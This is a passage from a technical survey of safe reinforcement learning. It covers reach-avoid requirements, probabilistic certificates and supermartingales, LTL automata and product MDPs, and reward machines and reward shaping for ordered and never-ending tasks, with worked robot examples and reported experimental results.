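The decay rate also leaves out risks at the start of a run. A robot that falls in 20% of its attempts to stand up, but hardly ever once it is walking, has a decay rate close to 1. Checking that at most 1% of ten-second episodes end in a fall therefore requires $c\,\varphi(s)$ for the starting state as well as γ, and the approximation may be inaccurate over such a short time.

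## Reaching a target without entering danger on the way

A delivery robot that never leaves its charging station avoids every fall and collision but delivers nothing. A reach-avoid requirement rules this out by setting a minimum probability that the robot reaches a target without entering an unsafe state on the way.

Let $T$ be the first step at which a run enters the target, with $T=\infty$ if it never does. The reach-avoid event is the set of runs for which

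$$T<\infty\quad\text{and}\quad s_0,s_1,\dots,s_T\ \text{are all safe}$$

In PCTL, the formula $P_{\ge 0.95}[\neg\text{unsafe}\ \mathrm{U}\ \text{target}]$ means that the agent must have at least a 95% probability of reaching the target without entering an unsafe state first. Events after the agent reaches the target don't count, so a robot that delivers its parcel and then drives into a wall still succeeds. To cover collisions on the trip home, the modeller has to include that trip in the task.

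The highest reach-avoid probability satisfies the same recursive equation as the highest reachability probability, except that every unsafe state becomes a dead end with value 0. The highest reach-avoid probability is again the least solution of its equation.

If the probability of reaching the target safely must be at least 95%, the other 5% of runs could all end in accidents or all end with the robot stuck. When a crash is much worse than a late parcel, the designer needs a separate, stricter limit on accidents.

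### Why multiplying the two probabilities fails

Multiplying the probability of reaching the target by the probability of staying safe gives the probability of doing both only if the two events are independent, which they rarely are.

Suppose robot A finds its aisle clear and arrives safely in half of its runs. In the other half, it hits a shelf and never arrives. Robot B takes a forbidden shortcut and arrives in half of its runs, and in the other half it waits at its station. A's reach-avoid probability is 0.5 and B's is 0, even though each robot arrives with probability 0.5 and stays safe with probability 0.5. Multiplying those two probabilities gives 0.25 for both robots, which is wrong in each case.

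If runs end at the target, the probability $a$ of arriving and the probability $b$ of staying safe give only a range for the reach-avoid probability, from $a+b-1$ (or 0, if that is negative) to the smaller of $a$ and $b$. With $a=b=0.95$, the range is 0.90 to 0.95, so it is narrow when both probabilities are high.

Finding the best policy for each requirement separately and multiplying their probabilities can overestimate the chance that one policy meets both. Suppose the only way to the target leads through danger. One policy reaches the target with probability 1 and another avoids danger with probability 1, so the product is 1, but the best reach-avoid probability is 0 because no single policy can do both.

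### Reach-avoid learning without chance

The same mistake is possible in a system without randomness, where the question is only whether the agent can succeed from a given state. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, study the reach-avoid set, the states from which the agent can reach the target without entering danger first. They point out that this set is not the intersection of the states from which the agent can reach the target and the states from which it can stay safe forever. From some states in the intersection, the agent can either reach the target or stay safe, but not both.

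The reach-avoid set can also contain states that are not in the intersection. In the simplest example, a particle moves upwards at a constant speed and can only steer left or right. It has to reach a box without hitting an obstacle or leaving a rectangle. It always leaves the rectangle eventually, so it cannot stay safe forever from any state. From many positions, however, it can pass through the box first.

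To compute the set, Hsu and colleagues give each state two numbers. The number $l(s)$ is zero or negative exactly in the target, and $g(s)$ is positive exactly in the unsafe states. Both usually measure distances. The value of a state is then

$$V(s)=\max\Big\{g(s),\ \min\big\{l(s),\ \min_u V(s_u)\big\}\Big\}$$

where $s_u$ is the state to which action $u$ leads. The inner minimum lets the agent either count the current state as its arrival or continue. The outer maximum makes the value positive if the current state is unsafe. The reach-avoid set consists of the states where $V$ is at most 0.

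Repeated updates with this equation may not converge, so Hsu and colleagues add a discount factor γ. They prove that the resulting set always lies inside the true set and, under mild conditions, grows towards it as γ approaches 1.

This guarantee applies to the exact solution, and a neural network only approximates it. On a simulated car that had to reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one, the rate at which the network predicted success and the learned policy then failed was 6.6% or 7.9%, depending on how sharply the car could turn. It was 20% for a lunar lander, and 23.3% for a game in which one car tries to reach a target before another catches it. With an accurate simulator, one can instead run the learned policy forward from the state in question and see what happens. For the car, this reduced the rate of false successes to zero. (It is also the basis of a reach-avoid shield,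 which a later section covers.)

The method produces a set of states and a policy, but no probability. A value of −0.3 is a margin, typically a distance, and doesn't measure how often the agent would succeed if its movements were noisy. One can treat the noise as an opponent, as in the game with two cars, and keep only the states from which the agent succeeds under every possible disturbance. This approach would exclude a state from which a lander succeeds in 99% of gusts. If gusts can be arbitrarily strong, it may exclude every state.

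### Arriving safely on the least battery

A delivery robot should usually do more than arrive safely. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, consider a warehouse vehicle that has to reach a loading dock without hitting anyone. It must succeed with probability at least $p$, and among the policies that achieve this it should use the least battery. Suppose it has three options:

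| Option | Battery used | Probability of safe arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the station | 0 | 0 |
| Short aisle, where people walk | 10 | 0.90 |
| Long way round | 30 | 0.99 |

With $p=0.95$, a robot that must commit to one option takes the long way. If it may randomise, it can take the long way with probability 5/9 and the short aisle otherwise, which meets the requirement exactly and uses about 21 units on average. With $p=0.5$, the lowest-cost policy is to stay at the station in 44% of runs and take the short aisle in the rest. This meets the requirement, but most warehouse managers would be unhappy with it. The policy does no better because the objective is to minimise cost, with no reward for exceeding $p$.

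One can pose this problem as a constrained MDP for a single starting state, as long as nothing is discounted. A reward of 1 for safe arrival turns the reach-avoid probability into an expected sum, just as a cost of 1 did for bankruptcy. Pan and colleagues say the problem can't be posed this way, but they apply their requirement to each state separately, and deep-learning methods for constrained MDPs usually discount.

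They divide the states by whether some policy can achieve a reach-avoid probability of at least $p$. Where one can, the agent should minimise its cost while keeping the probability at $p$ or above. Where none can, it should ignore the cost and maximise the probability. For example, if a robot can succeed at most 70% of the time from its current state, it should still aim for 70% even though $p$ is higher.

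#### Certificates

The agent doesn't know its reach-avoid probability, so Pan and colleagues use certificates. A certificate for a policy is a function that never exceeds the policy's true reach-avoid probability. If its value in a state is at least $p$, the policy meets the requirement from there. The simplest one is 1 in the target, 0 in unsafe states, and elsewhere

$$v(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[v(s')]$$

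where $s'$ is the next state. This is the average of $\gamma^T$ over all runs, with failures counted as 0, so it can't exceed the probability of success. Pan and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Bai Xue, one of the paper's authors, that if the true probability is above $p$, there is always some γ below 1 for which the certificate reaches $p$.

An agent that learns from this equation gets no signal until it first reaches the target, and it may learn to stay near the start to save battery. Pan and colleagues therefore use a surrogate equation, similar to the one from Hsu and colleagues but with an average over next states:

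$$V(s)=\max\big\{h(s),\ \min\{g(s),\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[V(s')]\}\big\}$$

The function $h$ is $M$ in unsafe states and $-M$ elsewhere, for some positive constant $M$. The function $g$ is now $-M$ in the target and positive elsewhere. Its positive values can vary from state to state, which gives the agent a denser signal. Pan and colleagues prove that $-V/M$ is a certificate where $V$ is negative.

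This certificate is often low because the surrogate equation counts an accident as −1 instead of 0. Suppose the next step leads to the target with probability 0.9 and to an unsafe state with probability 0.1. Then $V=\gamma(0.1M-0.9M)$ and the certificate is $0.8\gamma$, whereas the simple one would be $0.9\gamma$.

Discounting lowers the certificate further on long runs. With $\gamma=0.999$, which the experiments used, a policy that always arrives safely after 700 steps has a certificate of 0.496, so it fails a requirement of 0.5. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the average of $\gamma^T$ over successful runs, which another network estimates. This gives the correct value of 1 in this example. They don't claim that the corrected number is a certified bound, so their algorithm, RAPCPO, works with estimates.

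RAPCPO builds on PPO. At each update, it splits the visited states by whether the corrected estimate is at least $p$. In states below $p$, it optimizes only for a higher reach-avoid probability. In the others, it also optimizes for a lower cost. If the two gradients conflict, it removes from each the component that opposes the other, then adds the results. Because it keeps raising the probability even where the requirement is already met, the success rate usually ends up above $p$.

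Pan and colleagues prove, for finite MDPs and suitable step sizes, that the algorithm converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy, which no small change can improve. A very different policy might still perform much better. This guarantee also applies only to the surrogate problem, which can differ from the original.

#### The tests

The experiments used the physics simulator MuJoCo and a threshold of $p=0.5$. Three tasks were deterministic: moving a point robot to a goal, flying a fixed-wing aircraft and swinging up a pendulum. In two others, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged "half-cheetah" had to reach a target safely with 10% random noise on their actions.

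Pan and colleagues compared RAPCPO with five other methods. RC-PPO solves the minimum-cost problem but assumes a deterministic environment. RESPO, Sauté and CPPO limit cumulative costs, with CPPO using CVaR to do so. These three need a cost budget, which Pan and colleagues set to the average cost that RAPCPO had achieved. The fifth method was PPO with a fixed weight on the cost.

The table shows average costs over all runs in the two noisy tasks. Pan and colleagues give most success rates only in plots, but they list average costs for successful runs, failed runs and all runs, from which one can work out a rough success rate:

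| Method | Hopper: cost, implied success | Half-cheetah: cost, implied success |
|---|---|---|
| RAPCPO | 43, 91% | 43, 78% |
| Sauté | 57, 43% | 51, 35% |
| RC-PPO | 65, 92% | 71, 77% |
| CPPO | 69, 52% | 57, 37% |
| RESPO | 73, 95% | 82, 84% |
| PPO, fixed weight | 107, 85% | 122, 75% |

The paper also gives RAPCPO's success rates directly, as 94% and 80%, so the implied rates seem accurate to within a few points. RAPCPO had the lowest cost in both tasks by a clear margin. Pan and colleagues say that it also had higher success rates than the other methods, but the implied rates for RESPO are at least as high. Sauté and CPPO had fairly low costs partly because they did not complete the task.

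Replacing the simple certificate's equation with the surrogate equation raised the success rate from 32% to 94% for the hopper and from 44% to 80% for the half-cheetah, with the same amount of training.

Pan and colleagues also varied $p$ for the hopper. At $p = 0$ it hardly moved. Between 0.1 and 0.7 it usually reached the target at a moderate cost, and above 0.7 the cost rose sharply while the success rate barely improved. The threshold therefore works more like a tuning parameter than a probability that the user can set. A user who asks for a 50% success rate gets 94%, and may incur a higher cost than 50% would have required.

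### Proving the probability with a supermartingale

If the designer knows the equations of motion and the distribution of the noise, a computer can prove that a policy meets its threshold. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, do this with a function they call a reach-avoid supermartingale. It gives every state $x$ a value $V(x)$ that meets four conditions:

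1. $V(x)\ge 0$ in every state.
2. $V(x)\le 1$ in every starting state.
3. $V(x)\ge \frac{1}{1-p}$ in every unsafe state.
4. In every state outside the target where $V(x)\le\frac{1}{1-p}$, the average value after the next step is lower than $V(x)$ by at least some fixed $\varepsilon>0$.

For $p=0.95$, the unsafe level is $1/0.05=20$. A run's value starts at 1 or less and tends to fall at every step, but it would have to climb to 20 for an accident to happen.

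Suppose a cart starts one metre from its target, with a drop on the other side, four metres from the target. At each step it moves one metre towards the target with probability 0.8 and one metre towards the drop with probability 0.2. The following values meet all four conditions for $p=0.95$:

| Distance from target | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (drop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
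| Average value after the next step | – | 0.87 | 2.6 | 7.8 | – |

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose average after the next step is never higher than its current value. Here the quantity is $V$ along the run, except that it becomes 0 once the run enters the target and stops changing once it reaches the unsafe level. As with Huh and Yang's function $L$, the average never exceeds the starting value, which here is at most 1. If the run reaches 20 with probability $q$, this contributes at least $20q$ to the average, so $q\le 1/20$. In general, a supermartingale $X_t$ that is never negative satisfies

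$$\Pr\Big(\sup_t X_t\ge\lambda\Big)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[X_0]}{\lambda}$$

and $\lambda=\frac{1}{1-p}$ gives a probability of at most $1-p$.

This limits the risk of entering an unsafe state, but the robot must also reach the target. The value falls by at least ε per step on average and can't become negative, so a run can't stay outside the target and below the unsafe level forever. It reaches one or the other in at most $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average. The robot therefore enters the target before any unsafe state with probability at least 0.95. This guarantee applies from every starting state but sets no deadline for reaching the target.

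The cart's values imply a slightly stronger bound. The drop has a value of 27, so the probability is at least 1 − 1/27, or 96.3%. The exact probability, from the gambler's formula, is 98.8%.

#### Learning and checking the function

For a robot with continuous states, Žikelić and colleagues represent both $V$ and the policy as neural networks. Their program has a learner, which trains the two networks to meet the conditions at a set of sample points, and a verifier, which tries to prove that $V$ meets them everywhere. If the verifier finds a point where it can't prove this, it adds the point to the training set and the learner retrains the networks.

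The verifier can't test infinitely many states, so it places a grid over them and tests a stricter version of the fourth condition at the grid points. The average value must fall by more than $\tau K$, where $\tau$ is the grid spacing and $K$ is an upper limit on how quickly the functions can change. If the stricter condition holds at the grid points, the original condition also holds between them. A finer grid makes the test less strict, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If the program runs out of time, it returns "unknown", which doesn't show that the policy is unsafe.

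Žikelić and colleagues ran the program for up to three hours on three tasks and recorded the highest threshold it could prove. They compared it with an earlier certificate that only proves arrival, from which they worked out a safety bound afterwards:

| Task | Reach-avoid supermartingale | Earlier certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear system with limited controls | 93.3% | 83.4% |
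| Inverted pendulum with noise | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Steering between two obstacles | 90.4% | none |

These are lower bounds, so the policies may succeed more often. A further experiment started with policies that had much less training. The program proved nothing on any task when it could only search for $V$. When it could also change the policy, it proved a success probability of at least 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacles, but still nothing for the pendulum.

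#### Combining certificates

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), by Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, chains these guarantees. It splits a long task into a graph of reach-avoid steps, such as getting from one room to the next without touching a wall, and learns a policy and a certificate for each step. Here the probabilities can be multiplied, because each certificate covers every state in which the previous step can end. If the first step succeeds with probability at least 0.95, and the second does so from wherever the first ends, both succeed with probability at least 0.9025. For ten such steps the guarantee falls to about 60%, and guaranteeing 95% for all ten would require about 99.5% for each.

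Thresholds this high require very large values of $V$ in unsafe states, which makes the function harder to learn. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* therefore proves a tighter bound. If $V$ shrinks on average by a factor γ at each step, and a run needs at least $N$ steps to climb from 1 to the unsafe level λ, the probability of failure is at most

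$$\frac{\gamma^N}{\lambda}$$

instead of $1/\lambda$. The cart's values shrink by a factor of about 0.87 and it needs at least three steps to reach the drop, so its guarantee improves from 96.3% to 97.6%.

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method in Stochastic Nine Rooms, which has nine connected rooms and random disturbances. With typical figures for this environment, a 99.9% guarantee requires an unsafe level of about 110 under the new bound, compared with 1,000 under the old one. They report that the program could solve complex tasks there with formal guarantees, and that splitting the tasks into steps was necessary.

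Pan and colleagues have since used Xue's theory of discounted certificates without a model of the environment, but their method no longer provides a proof. Other researchers have tried to compute the probability of reaching the target without entering danger.

### Learning the probability from its differential equation

Hoshino and Nakahira (August 2026) point out in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* that certificate methods typically produce a lower bound or a set that is too small. Their method directly approximates the highest reach-avoid probability for every state and every amount of time left before a deadline. It applies to systems that move continuously under random disturbances.

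Hoshino and Nakahira first turn the probability into an ordinary undiscounted return, much as Geibel and Wysotzki did with risk. They add the remaining time to the state, make the target and the unsafe states absorbing, and give a reward of 1 at the deadline if the run is in the target.

In continuous time, the highest probability also satisfies a partial differential equation. In their simplest test, a point moves along a line at a speed $u$ between −1 and 1, with random noise, and has two seconds to reach position 2. There are no unsafe states. If $v(\tau,x)$ is the highest probability of success from position $x$ with time τ left, then

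$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial\tau}=\max_{-1\le u\le 1}\Big(u\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\Big)+\frac12\,\frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial x^2}$$

for $x<2$, with $v=1$ at the target and $v=0$ at every other position when no time is left. The best policy is always to move right at full speed, and from position 0 it succeeds with a probability of about 0.63.

A physics-informed neural network learns such a function by reducing its error in the equation and at the boundary. But a function that is 0 almost everywhere satisfies the equation there, because all its derivatives are 0. Training can therefore settle on a nearly constant function that gives no information about the probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this because it learns from what happens in actual runs, but its estimates of the probability tend to be less accurate.

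Hoshino and Nakahira combine reinforcement learning with training on the differential equation. They start with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, then gradually add the errors in the equation and at the boundary to the training loss. In the test on the line, they trained each method ten times. TD3 alone learned a good policy every time but estimated the probability less accurately than the combined method. Training on the differential equation alone failed in six of the ten runs, even though its errors in the equation and at the boundary were small. The combined method learned a nearly optimal policy every time, and its estimates were about as accurate as those from the four successful runs that used only the equation.

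The larger test was a simulated car that had to get into a controlled drift without spinning, leaving the road or otherwise losing control. The state has eight variables, including the time left, more than grid methods can usually handle. Increasing the weight of the differential equation too quickly ruined the policy, so Hoshino and Nakahira had an AI coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, choose the next weights after each round of training.

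To check the results, they simulated many runs from each of a set of states and compared the share that succeeded with the learned probability. The mean squared error was 0.0586 for the combined method, and 0.0657 and 0.0636 for two versions of TD3. The combined method was more accurate than TD3 far from the states that the TD3 policy usually visits, but less accurate near them.

A mean squared error of 0.0586 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.24 in the probability. The estimates are accurate enough to show roughly where the car can recover, but the error is far too large to check a requirement of 95%. Hoshino and Nakahira also prove that small errors in the equation and at the boundary imply a small error in the probability. However, their bound contains a constant whose size they don't give, and the proof assumes that noise affects every state variable. The drifting car doesn't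 meet this assumption because one of its state variables, the friction of the road, stays constant throughout a run.

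## Visiting places in a given order

A robot that has to collect a parcel at shelf A and take it to desk B must visit the two places in that order. When it reaches the desk, its location doesn't show whether it has been to the shelf. The recursive equations for reaching a target therefore don't apply until the modeller adds a record of the visit to the state, like the bank balance in the bankruptcy example. If the requirement is a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a program can work out what to add.

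LTL, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977, shares the operators $\mathrm{F}$ ("eventually"), $\mathrm{G}$ ("always") and $\mathrm{U}$ ("until") with PCTL but has no probabilities inside its formulas. Each formula is true or false of a complete run, so it defines an event.

To express an order, one nests the operators. The phrase "visit A, then B" has two readings:

$$\text{loose: }\ \mathrm{F}(A\wedge\mathrm{F}\,B)\qquad\qquad\text{strict: }\ \neg B\ \mathrm{U}\ (A\wedge\mathrm{F}\,B)$$

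The loose formula requires the run to visit A and later B, but also allows it to pass through B before reaching A. The strict formula forbids B until the run has visited A. The loose formula suits the parcel task, since passing the desk empty-handed does no harm. A hospital robot that must be disinfected at A before entering ward B needs the strict formula.

### Turning an order into a place to reach

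An automaton for a formula has a finite number of memory states. It starts in one of them, and after each step of the run, the labels of the robot's new state determine the next memory state.

For the loose reading, three memory states are enough: "A not visited", "A visited" and "done". The automaton moves to "A visited" when the run visits A, and from there to "done" when the run visits B. A visit to B before A changes nothing. For the strict reading, such a visit leads to a fourth memory state, "failed". The automaton never leaves "done" or "failed".

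One then combines the automaton with the original MDP into a product MDP:

1. Each state of the product is a pair $(s,q)$ of an original state and a memory state.
2. The starting pair consists of the original starting state and the automaton's starting memory state.
3. The actions stay the same. If an action leads from $s$ to $s'$ with some probability, it leads from $(s,q)$ to $(s',q')$ with the same probability, where $q'$ is the memory state that follows $q$ when the automaton reads the labels of $s'$.
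4. The goal consists of all pairs whose memory state is "done".

In some papers the automaton reads the labels of $s$ instead of $s'$, which delays its memory by one step. A run of the product enters the goal exactly when the original run satisfies the formula, so visiting the places in order reduces to reaching the goal in the product.

A policy that depends only on the current pair is enough to maximise this probability. In the original MDP, it corresponds to a policy with memory, because the agent has to run the automaton alongside the environment. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) point out in *DeepLTL* that a program never needs to build the whole product and only has to update the current memory state as the run proceeds.

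Suppose the robot stands in the middle of three cells, with A on its left and B on its right. It can aim for either side, but it slips to the other side with probability 0.1. From either side it returns to the middle. Let $x$ be the highest probability of success from the middle after the robot has visited A. Aiming right then either finishes the task or takes the robot back to A, which costs only time, so

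$$x=0.9+0.1x,\qquad x=1$$

At the start, the robot aims left. Under the strict reading, it reaches A with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails at once, so its probability of success is 0.9. Under the loose reading, an early slip to B also only delays the robot, so the probability is 1.

Memory becomes important when time is short. If the robot has one attempt for each leg, it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, provided it remembers whether it has seen A. A robot that sees only its location has to treat both attempts alike. If it reaches A with probability $a$ on each attempt, it succeeds with probability $a(1-a)$, which is at most 0.25, and it gets that by tossing a fair coin. The table gives the best achievable probabilities:

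| Attempts in total | Strict, remembers A | Strict, sees only location | Loose, remembers A | Loose, sees only location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| No limit | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

With two attempts, a clock would work as well as a memory of A, because the robot could aim left first and right second. With no limit on attempts, the robot that sees only its location does as well as the one that remembers A, because it can keep aiming left until it slips to B. This takes ten attempts on average instead of about 1.1.

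### When the reduction works

Many events reduce in the same way. In *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes*, Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues (2016) prove that the highest and lowest probabilities of an event in the original process equal those of the corresponding event in the product, even if the process has infinitely many states. The proof matches each policy in one process with a policy in the other that gives the event the same probability. This is possible because the memory state depends only on the run so far, so a policy that uses it is an ordinary history-dependent policy.

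The example is a power network with two towns. Each town has a wind farm and an energy store, and both draw on a shared nuclear plant. The operator must bring either town's stored energy up to a target level and hold it there while bringing up the other's, without letting either store run empty. The automaton has five memory states: a start state, two that record which town reached its target first, "done" and "failed". The run fails if the first town's level drops below its target before the second town reaches its own.

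The automaton here only has to reach "done", so the event reduces to reachability. Tkachev and colleagues reduce another class to repeated reachability, where a run has to visit a set of states infinitely often.

### Requirements that never end

A security robot that must patrol A and B forever is an example of repeated reachability. The formula is

$$\mathrm{G}\,\mathrm{F}\,A\ \wedge\ \mathrm{G}\,\mathrm{F}\,B$$

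$\mathrm{G}\,\mathrm{F}\,A$ means that at every point of the run another visit to A lies ahead, so the run visits A infinitely often. The automaton needs two memory states, "A next" and "B next". The robot completes a round each time it reaches B while the memory state is "B next", and the automaton accepts the run if the robot completes infinitely many rounds. An automaton with this kind of acceptance condition is a Büchi automaton. The events that Büchi automata can describe are called ω-regular. They include every event that LTL can express and some that it can't, such as "the run is in A at every second step".

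In a finite MDP, one can use end components to reduce repeated reachability further. With probability 1, a run eventually stays in some end component, where the agent can visit every state again and again. The best probability of patrolling forever is therefore the best probability of reaching an end component of the product in which the robot can complete rounds. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, call an end component accepting if every run that stays in it satisfies the requirement. This reduction isn't generally available with infinitely many states, and Tkachev and colleagues have only partial results for repeated reachability in that case.

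Some requirements have no deterministic Büchi automaton. The standard example is $\mathrm{F}\,\mathrm{G}\,A$, "eventually stay in A forever". The state of a deterministic automaton depends only on the run so far, which cannot show whether the robot has left A for the last time. One solution is to minimise the probability of the opposite event, "be outside A infinitely often", which has a deterministic Büchi automaton.

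Another solution is to let the robot decide when to commit to staying in A. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton for this requirement starts in the memory state "not committed" and has a jump to "committed". The jump becomes an extra action in the product MDP that doesn't move the robot. After the jump, a single step outside A means failure. A robot that can stay in A can wait until it gets there to jump, without reducing its chance of success. More general nondeterministic automata can cause problems because, as Hahn and colleagues explain, the right choice may depend on events that haven't happened yet.

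### Rewards for an order

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent needs a reward to learn from. In the example of three cells with two attempts, no reward on the original states and actions can capture the requirement. A run that visits A and then B passes through the same state-action pairs as one that visits B and then A, so both have the same undiscounted sum of rewards, although only the first satisfies the requirement.

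A reward machine solves this by making the reward also depend on a memory state. Alur and colleagues define it as an automaton that reads the states of the run and has a separate reward function for each memory state. An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with one memory state. For the ordered visit, the machine gives a reward of 1 when the memory state changes to "done" and 0 at every other step. The expected undiscounted return is then the probability of the event.

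Hahn and colleagues explain why the frequency of rewards can mislead when a requirement never ends. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for every completed round, which is a natural choice. One policy is certain to complete a round every ten steps. Another completes a round at every step in half of its runs and none in the other half. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first has an expected return of about 9 and the second about 50, so the agent prefers the second policy even though it fails half the time. Moving the discount factor closer to 1 doesn't help, because the long-run average rewards are 0.1 and 0.5 per step.

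In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues made the first attempt at a general scheme. They used Rabin automata, which have one or more pairs of "bad" and "good" transitions. A run satisfies the requirement if, for at least one pair, it takes good transitions infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often. They gave each pair its own reward function, with a penalty for bad transitions and a reward for good ones. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1, then maximising one of these rewards with suitable settings produces such a policy. Hahn and colleagues show that the method can fail. One difficulty is that chance may determine which pair the agent can satisfy. An agent trained on the reward for the first pair is not rewarded for satisfying the second, even in runs where only the second can be satisfied.

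#### Discounting only completed rounds

Hahn and colleagues use limit-deterministic Büchi automata instead and reduce the problem to reachability. Each time the agent completes a round, the run ends in a success state with a small probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues. A run that would complete $n$ rounds reaches the success state with probability $1-\zeta^n$, and one that would complete rounds forever reaches it with probability 1. As ζ approaches 1, the highest probability of reaching the success state approaches the highest probability of satisfying the requirement.

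The reward comes late, however. With ζ = 0.99, the run reaches the success state after 100 rounds on average. If a round takes 50 steps, that is 5,000 steps. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, change the scheme so that the agent gets its rewards earlier, and show that the result is equivalent to a biased form of discounting. The idea is to apply the discount only when the agent completes a round. If the first round earns 1 − ζ and each later one earns ζ times as much as the one before, the total for $n$ rounds is

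$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(1-\zeta)\,\zeta^k=1-\zeta^n$$

This is the same score as before, but the agent no longer has to wait for it. The policy that is certain to complete a round every ten steps now scores 1, and the policy that works in half of its runs scores 0.5.

Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) use a similar scheme, with one discount factor for accepting steps and another, much closer to 1, for all other steps. As both factors approach 1, the agent's score approaches the satisfaction probability. Hasanbeig and colleagues also reward visits to accepting states, but they don't reward the same part of a task again until the agent has completed the other parts.

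All of these guarantees hold in the limit, and a fixed ζ can still select the wrong policy. Suppose one policy patrols forever in 90% of runs and never completes a round in the others, while another always breaks down after 1,000 rounds. With ζ = 0.99, the first scores 0.9 and the second more than 0.9999. The first has the higher score only if ζ is above about 0.9977. (Many owners might well prefer the robot that always manages 1,000 rounds, in which case "forever" was the wrong requirement.)

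Jackermeier and Abate give a bound on the loss, which they derive from a 2023 theorem by Voloshin and colleagues. If an agent discounts only its visits to accepting states, by a factor γ, then its probability of satisfying the requirement is below the best possible by at most

$$2\,O\,\ln(1/\gamma)$$

Here $O$ is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes in runs that fail. If $O$ is 1,000, a factor of 0.99 gives a bound of about 20, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. A factor of 0.9999 gives a bound of 0.2. The user generally doesn't know $O$ in advance, so the bound is consistent with the result that LTL requirements have no general sample bounds.

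#### Long-run averages

Maximising a long-run average reward also avoids discounting, and it works for reaching a goal. But *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that no method can translate every ω-regular requirement into an average of rewards on the original states and actions while preserving the best policies, because a long-run average ignores anything that happens only finitely often. For example, a robot that checks in at A once and then stays at its base gets the same average as one that never leaves the base.

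With a reward machine, a visit to A can change the reward for all later steps. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* constructs a reward machine for every ω-regular requirement and proves that any policy that maximizes average reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the requirement. The machine's input must include the MDP's transitions, because an earlier result showed that the labels alone aren't enough.

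These methods treat the formula as the whole objective. Someone who wants a robot to patrol forever and also save energy needs to combine the formula with an ordinary reward. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) does this for discounted rewards by adding numerical rewards to a Büchi automaton, and *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) covers long-run average rewards.

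### Making rewards less rare

Even a correct reward may be too rare to learn from. An agent that explores at random might never visit three distant places in the right order, and until it does, every reward it receives is 0.

Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives*, add a reward for getting closer. They use symbolic automata, whose transitions depend on conditions such as $x\ge 22$, so a program can calculate how far the agent is from triggering the next one. Let $\Phi(s,q)$ be an estimate of the distance still to travel: the distance to the next region plus the distances between the regions after it. A step from $(s,q)$ to $(s',q')$ then earns

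$$R+\Phi(s,q)-\Phi(s',q')$$

where $R$ is the original reward for completing the task.

In the experiments, an agent on a grid could move in eight directions or stay where it was. With probability 0.1, it slipped into a direction next to the one it had chosen. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained each method five times with Q-learning and regularly tested each policy on 100 runs.

The agent had to visit regions A, B and C in a given order on a 25 by 25 grid, with each region in a different corner. When rewarded only for completing the whole sequence, the agent learned nothing useful in 50,000 training epochs. An earlier method, which also rewards each change of memory state, did no better because it gives no information until the agent reaches the next region. With the distance-based reward, the agent learned to complete the sequence relatively quickly.

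On a 16-by-16 grid, the agent could either visit A, B and D in that order or go to C and then D. The route through C has fewer legs but is much longer because of obstacles. The method that rewards changes of memory state favoured this route and did poorly. The distance-based reward did much better. Balakrishnan and colleagues were surprised that rewarding only task completion also did much better.

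They state that the added reward doesn't change which policies are best. When runs have a time limit, this can fail unless the program sets Φ to 0 at the end of every run. Otherwise, the added terms over a complete run sum to the estimated distance at the start minus the estimated distance at the end. The distance at the end is 0 if the run succeeds, but a failed run loses more reward the farther it ends from the goal. If success earns 10, a policy that succeeds half the time and otherwise ends 10 cells away scores 5 − 5 = 0, ignoring the constant for the start. One that succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise ends one cell away scores 4 − 0.6 = 3.4, so the agent would prefer it even though it succeeds less often.

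Dividing the environment is another way to deal with rare rewards. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to reach a distant location in a grid with moving adversaries. A standard deep-learning method never found a policy that reached the target, even with extra rewards to guide it. The researchers then divided the grid into rooms, trained policies for leaving each room safely, and computed a plan for choosing among them. The combined controller succeeded with high probability, close to what their model had predicted.

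### One agent for many formulas

The agents described so far must be retrained for every new formula. Jackermeier and Abate's method, DeepLTL, trains one agent that can follow formulas it has never seen. It breaks each formula into a sequence of reach-avoid tasks. For the strict order, the first task is to reach A while avoiding B, and the second is to reach B.

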